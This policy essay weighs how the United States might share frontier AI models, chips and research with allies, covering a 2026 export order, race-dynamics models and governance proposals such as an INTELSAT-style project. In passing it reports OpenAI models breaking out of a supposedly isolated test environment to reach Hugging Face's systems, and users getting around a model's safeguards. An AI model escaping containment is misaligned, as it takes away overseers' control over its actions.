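On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found security flaws in all operating systems and web browsers, according to Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*. The company decided not to release it to the public. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 20 organizations, and later to about 150, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic chose them because they run or supply critical infrastructure such as banking, software and communications.

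On June 2 it said it would admit about 150 more organizations in some 15 countries. The same day Trump signed an executive order asking developers to show their strongest models to the government before anyone else saw them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that a classified threshold decides which models the order covers. Officials apply this capability threshold to models, to decide which ones need a review, and not to the countries that might want to use them.

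Anthropic released two models on June 9, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national", in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government and a company using the models had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign, so it cut off all customers.

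The order, as RUSI quotes it, made no exception for allies and treated British and French officials the same as Chinese ones. Its wording covered even the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had been testing American models before release. The companies had given the institute that access, and Anthropic could not continue to provide it in violation of an American order.

On June 26, Commerce loosened the order to let Anthropic supply Mythos to some American companies the department trusted, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in steps because of the government's concerns, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

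The European Union got less access than it wanted. At the start of July it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, but was still trying to get Mythos through Project Glasswing. In late June, while Fable and Mythos were still closed to foreigners, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. The United States valued their help with its supply chain but still did not let them keep access to its best models. Axios concluded that allies now count as trusted partners only in some cases.

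The ban on foreign users is no longer in force. By November Anthropic was offering the public a successor, Fable 5.2. Mythos 5 was again available only to chosen organizations, and Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked that partners take part in such decisions "rather than having something that gets imposed". In the same weeks, a group of companies in Britain, including BAE Systems, announced that they would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

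### Renting chips, and China's draft list

Export controls stop Chinese companies from importing the best American chips, but until recently those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closed most of that gap. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS defines "significant" as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 chips by the White House's earlier conversion. Centers that already provide such customers with more than that have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

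The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sent there may end up in China. Buyers based in the United States are exempt. Thailand is a U.S. treaty ally, but BIS gave more weight to the risk of diversion. A data center has to show who its customers are, regardless of how advanced its country's AI is.

China proposed its own AI export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American diffusion rule also left such hosted access open. The draft exempts technology that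 is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft classifies technologies more than recipients, so it favors no ally and sets no level of progress that would qualify an ally for a license. The draft may signal a retreat from China's support for open-weight models, according to a later notice that appears beside *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. Even so, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

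### Supercomputers and AUKUS

Allies have also asked for time on American government computers. Pillar II of AUKUS, the defense pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, covers joint work on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together the Energy Department's supercomputers for AI research. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, all of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

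Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, objects that the order explains in detail how American companies can get access but gives foreign partners only one sentence, about collaboration "to the extent appropriate". He wants Congress to let AUKUS governments sign the same kind of research agreement that the companies use. Without it, he argues, Britain and Australia must build their own machines or negotiate separately for commercial cloud services, and the three countries will duplicate one another's work. Sofi admits that Pillar II was never designed to extend to the Energy Department, and he lists obstacles on both sides, one being that the United States and Australia do not recognize each other's security clearances. This is one commentator's argument, and he does not show that Britain or Australia formally asked and was refused.

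British weapon scientists visit the US Energy Department's laboratories under the Mutual Defence Agreement, so, oddly, Britain has a clearer right to discuss warheads there than to train an AI model.

### No test of progress

The table sorts these measures by what a recipient has to show.

| What the recipient must show | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | AUKUS access to Energy Department supercomputers | Proposed by one commentator |
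| Security against theft or diversion | Diffusion rule: chips and weights | Dropped in May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| Security against theft or diversion | Rule on remote use of chips | In force |
| Security against misuse | China's draft export controls | Draft |
| Payment or investment | Gulf data center deals | Under construction or planned |
| Usefulness to the United States | AI exports program | 33 groups chosen |
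| Usefulness in protecting critical systems | Project Glasswing | Continued after the June order |
| American nationality | June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted |
| American ownership | Genesis Mission partnerships | In force |
| Its own capability | None, though the "national champion" clause comes nearest | |

None of the measures resembles the substantial progress condition, which tied access to what a country had already achieved itself. Under the diffusion rule, France, which has Mistral, got the same treatment as Ireland. Chinese developers, the closest to the American frontier, face the tightest limits. Being an ally also does little by itself to determine access.

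The procedure also differs from that of 1958, when the president had to find that sharing was worth the risk and then wait while Congress reviewed a signed agreement. In the exports program, the commerce secretary makes a finding about the national interest that is a little like the president's. But the administration suspended the diffusion rule with a press release and cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 with a letter, and Congress had no waiting period in which to object to either action.

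### Hosted access and the guarded warhead

Hosted access resembles the warheads that American units guarded in Europe in the 1960s, since Washington can stop the use without recovering anything. IFP recommends cloud services run by American companies for countries that are not close allies for the same reason. A cloud operator can check who its customers are and cut them off, whereas a company that sells chips loses track of the chips once they are exported. The planned campus in the Emirates is even closer to the European arrangement, because American companies would run the models on foreign soil.

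The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for daily use. Allied crews trained for a war they hoped would not come, and the warheads helped to deter an attack even while locked up. A hosted model offers no protection when it is switched off, and because customers use it every day without asking Washington, a cutoff interrupts their work at once. NATO governments had also signed agreements that set out the terms, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 had a contract with a company and lost access three days after the model's release.

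CNAS reports that many governments fear American "kill switches" and want more control over their own data. It recommends confidential computing, a technique that hides a customer's data even from the company running the servers. That would address the concern about data, but a model's owner who keeps the weights can still end the service.

A hosted model also gives away more than a guarded warhead did, because customers can distill it.

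## Arguments for and against sharing AI only with near-peers

No government has tried a threshold rule for AI. Supporters of such a rule can borrow the Joint Committee's 1958 reasoning that American help could improve Britain's arsenal but not create one. Most objections are based on differences between a trained model and a bomb.

### What a near-peer gains, trades and protects

If an ally's developers are three months behind the leader, a transfer in December gives them roughly what they would have built by March. Under this argument, the transfer does not create a new AI power.

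A three-month lag is an average over many abilities, though, and the ally may be much further behind in the ones that worry governments. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat a strong American model on most of the benchmarks Moonshot chose. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government evaluators then tested its hacking ability on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. Moonshot's next model, in October, was far better at hacking, so the gap lasted only months. But in July a country with a model like Kimi K3 could have passed for a near-peer on a general index, and American weights would have given it a serious new cyberweapon.

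A near-peer also has something to trade. Britain brought work on explosives and electronics to the 1958 exchange, and an AI near-peer would bring training methods that the leader might not have tried. But a progress test ignores most of what allies can offer. Britain's AI Security Institute did not need to build a frontier model before producing the Kimi K3 assessment with its American counterpart. Sofi also cites Australian sonar recordings and data from British quantum sensors, which could be used to train models for joint defense work.

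The claim that a near-peer can already secure and safely handle the AI it receives is the weakest of the three. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable state. He was describing 2024, and companies have tightened security since. Even so, in July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and isolated the test poorly. They add that any organization can practice containment without owning a frontier model. If so, a government that cares about careful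 handling should test for it directly instead of relying on near-peer status.

### Theft and exclusion

Model weights are more like the code of a cyberweapon than the design of a physical weapon. Someone who steals the design may lack the materials and factories to build the weapon, but someone who steals the code has the weapon itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites this comparison between designs and code from earlier work.

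Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, and its developer recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That requirement would stop most lone criminals but few governments. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with about 100,000 chips, could run about 1,500 copies of the model.

Whoever holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. In the joint assessment, the evaluators switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The strongest of them broke all the way through a simulated company network in six or seven out of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 did so in one out of ten.

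Each new holder of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Suppose every organization with a copy has a 5 per cent chance of losing it each year, and the thefts are independent. With one holder the risk is 5 per cent, and with five it is about 23 per cent. Supporters of a near-peer rule can reply that a high threshold keeps the number of holders small, and that a near-peer has nearly equal weights of its own, so a thief who can break into its servers gains only the difference between the two sets. Both replies depend on the ally guarding its copy about as well as the leader does. If the ally's own risk is 20 per cent, adding that one holder raises the total from 5 to 24 per cent, slightly more than adding four holders with a 5 per cent risk each.

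A near-peer rule would also leave out most allies, and in late 2026 perhaps all of them. The excluded allies of 1958 got training and American warheads under guard, and hosted access to American models could serve the same purpose now. But an excluded ally today can download a Chinese model, and West Germany had no comparable option. According to RUSI, Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and American restrictions may push other countries toward Chinese models too. A near-peer rule is no worse in this respect than sharing weights with nobody, but it does little to win over the countries most likely to turn to China.

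### Building or renting

The threshold model in the nuclear case assumed that an ally without a bomb program got nothing. An ally can now rent frontier models. Let H be what hosted access is worth to it after fees, and q the chance that Washington cuts the access off. As before, B is the value of its own program, C the remaining cost, V the worth of the American technology it might receive, and p its estimate of the chance of receiving it. The ally builds if

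B + pV − C > (1 − q)H

With B = 60, C = 80 and V = 50 as before, and H = 20, the table shows the ally's gain from each choice.

| | Access is reliable (q = 0.1) | Access is unreliable (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| United States shares with nobody (p = 0) | Build −20, rent 18: it rents | Build −20, rent 8: it rents |
| United States shares with near-peers (p = 0.6) | Build 10, rent 18: it rents | Build 10, rent 8: it builds |

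In this example, the threshold rule and unreliable access together make the ally build, but neither is enough alone. The June 2026 order raised q for every foreign user. A threshold rule announced soon afterward would have come when it was most likely to change allies' decisions.

Some allies were moving that way without any promise of American weights. British companies planned a sovereign model, and the European Commission announced a technology package meant to strengthen the infrastructure behind frontier AI. These governments may value their own programs at more than 60. According to CNAS, Britain's minister for AI defined sovereignty as the state's ability "to have strategic leverage", and a domestic model can provide some leverage even if it is worse than the one they could rent.

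Rising costs discourage racing. Britain qualified once and its status never lapsed, but a near-peer in AI has to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If the cost C only doubles each year, it goes from 80 to 320 in two years, and no plausible V makes up for that. They conclude that training at the leaders' pace is out of reach for all but a handful of states, since two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems. The objection that a threshold rule rewards racing therefore applies to only a few allies, though they are the ones most able to race. It could also apply to a group of European countries that pooled their money, if the rule counted joint programs.

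### What race models find about closeness

Sharing with a near-peer narrows an already small gap. Researchers have studied whether close races are more dangerous, using models of the trade-off between speed and safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents the simplest model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds another team winning. At 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

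When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.8 ahead of an adversary, with enmity at 1, chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If stolen weights cut the lead to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 per cent. A leader only 0.2 ahead of an ally, with enmity at 0.2, has a safety level of 1 and takes every precaution.

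The risk also depends on what the teams know about capabilities. With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A third team raises that 42 per cent to 53 per cent, so an ally that starts its own program to qualify for help adds to the danger, at least if it is hostile.

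Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the strong assumption that the top score always wins with a chance of winning that depends on how decisive the race is. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 52 or 53 times in 100. At 20, it wins 88 times. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In their simulation with high enmity, making capabilities public increased the danger only when decisiveness was above about 6, where a 0.1 lead wins about 65 times in 100.

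A threshold rule requires an applicant to reveal how much progress it has made. If AI progress is still uncertain enough, that disclosure makes a race safer, but if small leads have become decisive, it makes the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues could not measure decisiveness in any real race, and they supported their model with historical illustrations. They also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser also runs risky tests, because each side then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

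In both models the states choose once. Stafford and colleagues let them wait, learn and decide when to use the technology. A laggard that is moderately hostile, or far behind, does not use a risky technology until it catches up, so helping it raises the danger. A capable laggard that is very hostile takes the risk of using it while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. In a version with more than two players, two leaders and one laggard could be safer than one leader and two laggards when enmity and laggard ability were moderate. This is the closest any of these models comes to representing a leader that helps an ally while an adversary trails.

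Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about closeness. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, they can hold back out of self-interest, and it no longer makes sense for both to race at full speed. In between, both racing and both holding back can be self-sustaining. In one example, a leader that slows briefly while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races on, so it slows only if it expects the rival to slow too. When both hold back, the leader keeps level with safety research while the follower catches up, and both then stay at that level. Fudenberg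 and Koh wrote about companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In the models that include enmity, reducing it never makes the race more dangerous. The models differ on how closeness in capability affects the danger. None includes a leader with one friend and one adversary, each with a different degree of enmity, which is the situation a near-peer rule is meant for. Within that limit, the models give clearer support for a rule based on whether the recipient is an ally than for one based on how advanced it is.

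*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both race. In one worked case, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At two behind, both sides keep the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard. This deal is nearly the reverse of the 1958 rule, because the recipient gets help for giving up its own research rather than for having made substantial progress. The model also suggests that the closest near-peers may be the hardest to persuade to hold back.

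### Weights, methods, test results and safety techniques

The 1958 law set different conditions for designs, parts, reactors and training. In AI, the case for a progress test varies at least as much with what a government wants to share.

A near-peer gains least from finished model weights, because its own are nearly as good. An ally with chips and no frontier model gains most, but a rule requiring substantial progress would exclude it. The 1958 law offers no precedent for transferring finished weights, since even Britain could not receive a complete weapon. The strongest reason to send weights abroad is that the ally could keep running the model if Washington changed its mind, which applies equally to allies at every level of progress.

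Training methods suit the 1958 rule best. Like weapon designs, they are most useful to a recipient that already has a program under way. They are also probably the most valuable thing to share if, as Anthropic believes, better algorithms have driven most recent progress. A less advanced ally could build on them only slowly, but if they leaked, an adversary that already has the chips could benefit at once. For a government sharing methods, how well the recipient keeps secrets therefore matters as much as how advanced it is.

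Test results show what a model can do but usually reveal little about how to build one. Whether sharing them is wise depends on which model of an AI race is closer to the truth. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two countries that either pause or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, makes the related point that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might encourage a confident leader to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, secrecy can undermine restraint. If firms keep internal models hidden for some months before release, one can build a lead before its rival notices, and at intermediate levels of danger restraint survives only when the delay is short enough.

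Armstrong's teams cannot respond to each other over time, as the firms in the other model can. Real developers can respond, and some have models they have not released, so the case for sharing test results seems stronger. Sharing them is even less dangerous among friendly countries, where enmity is low. A near-peer requirement would hinder this sharing because it would exclude the government institutes that do much of the testing.

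Safety techniques are the easiest to share with everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time to study models at each level of capability and draws people away from safety work, so a technique from abroad could replace some of the lost effort. But making a technology safer can tempt people to use it more recklessly. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity between the players is fairly low, they hold back from the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 per cent, and always use it if the chance is below about 17 per cent. A technique that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore leave everyone in more danger, while one that cut it to 1 per cent would help. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, and governments would have to treat those more like training methods.

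### Other ways to choose recipients

An alliance test would admit countries by their relationship with the United States. Sofi proposes a version of this test for allocating computing time to the AUKUS partners. Washington would approve agreed defense projects in advance, review exploratory ones case by case, and notify Congress of large allocations. Sofi would also forbid passing the results to third countries and let each ally keep control of models trained on its own military data. Britain and Australia would qualify regardless of what they could build. But an ally may have weak security, so the rule would need other conditions.

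A security test would measure how well the recipient protects what it receives. The Biden administration's diffusion rule included such conditions, though it mainly sorted countries into three groups. Protecting a model costs far less than training one, so a small country could pass, and countries competing to qualify would improve their security instead of building more frontier models. The test would not show what the recipient meant to do with the model.

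Belfield proposes judging countries by how they regulate. Governments would require companies to give notice of very large training runs, report on their security and their big data centers, and share safety test results. An international agency would certify each country's regime, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. A country with no AI company could qualify. He thinks chip controls are practical because many steps in making chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models suggest this has begun to happen.

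IFP favors hosted access for countries that are not close allies, and this avoids handing over model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski would add negotiated guarantees of access and have countries run some models on machines under their own control. Having the machines in the country does not by itself guarantee service. CNAS reports that Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centers in its Emirates region, where local rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad.

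A fixed qualifying date, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop any further race to qualify, but it would suit AI poorly. A date of January 1, 2026 would probably admit the United States and China but no American ally, and AI has no event as clear as a nuclear explosion to mark which countries qualify. Stafford and Trager suggest applying the date to research instead, so that the leader shares everything it learned up to then. A rolling version might share all research more than a year old with every ally. No country would have to prove progress, and the leader would give up little, since open models tend to match the frontier within a year.

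### A joint project on the INTELSAT model

INTELSAT, founded in 1964, built and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Congress had created an American company, Comsat, two years earlier to take the lead, partly because the telephone company AT&T might otherwise have dominated the business. The United States then negotiated an agreement with mostly allied countries. Members shared costs and profits, and engineers from the United States and Britain taught others how to build ground stations.

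INTELSAT members could use the satellites and owned a share of them, but they did not get the means to launch them. Launching remained centralized, which mattered because a launch site for satellites could also serve ballistic missiles. Countries did not have to show progress in satellite engineering to join. The arrangement was possible partly because the United States was well ahead and could set terms that others preferred to building their own networks.

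William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for AI in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people can. They argue that AGI will be mainly commercial, so Intelsat, which sold a service, is a better model than the wartime bomb project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill developed the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democracies would found the project, with votes tied to ownership and 52 per cent for the United States. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control of the weights. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

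Belfield favors a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies that would start with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Members could use the partnership's models over a network, or the partnership could send model weights to licensed, secure organizations.

A joint project would remove an ally's reason to build alone. But it would be harder to create than INTELSAT, because Congress set up Comsat before commercial satellites were earning money, while AI companies already have large businesses to give up. To hold a monopoly, the project would also need China's consent or some way to stop Chinese developers, who are only months behind. Sharing the work would also give more people the chance to leak secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did when he worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British team and passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

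### The same questions for each rule

| Rule | Does it reward an ally for building its own frontier models? | Which allies benefit? | Where could thieves find the leader's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-peer threshold | Yes | Few, and perhaps none in late 2026 | The leader and each near-peer |
| Alliance test | No | All treaty allies | Every ally that receives them |
| Security test | No | Those that can protect a model | Every recipient, behind better defenses |
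| Safety-conduct test for chips | No | Those with certified rules | Only the leader |
| Hosted access only | Only if access is unreliable | Nearly all | Only the leader and its data centers abroad |
| Fixed date for countries | No, once the date has passed | Probably none | The leader and any country that qualified |
| Joint project | No, if members ban outside training | Members | The project's sites and licensed recipients |

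The entries on theft are for cases where a government shares weights under the rule, except the entries for Belfield's chip test and hosted access. A security test would reduce the risk of theft at each site the most, and it could be added to any of the other tests.

Hosted access serves the most allies with the fewest copies, but its main weakness is that Washington can end it overnight. The Mutual Defence Agreement required a year's notice before either government stopped sharing information, while foreign users of Fable 5 got none. A similar clause in an agreement on hosted access would lower q, the ally's estimate of the chance of a cutoff, without transferring any weights. It would also limit how fast Washington could act if a model turned out to be dangerous, so it would need an emergency exception, and allies would want a say in what counted as an emergency.
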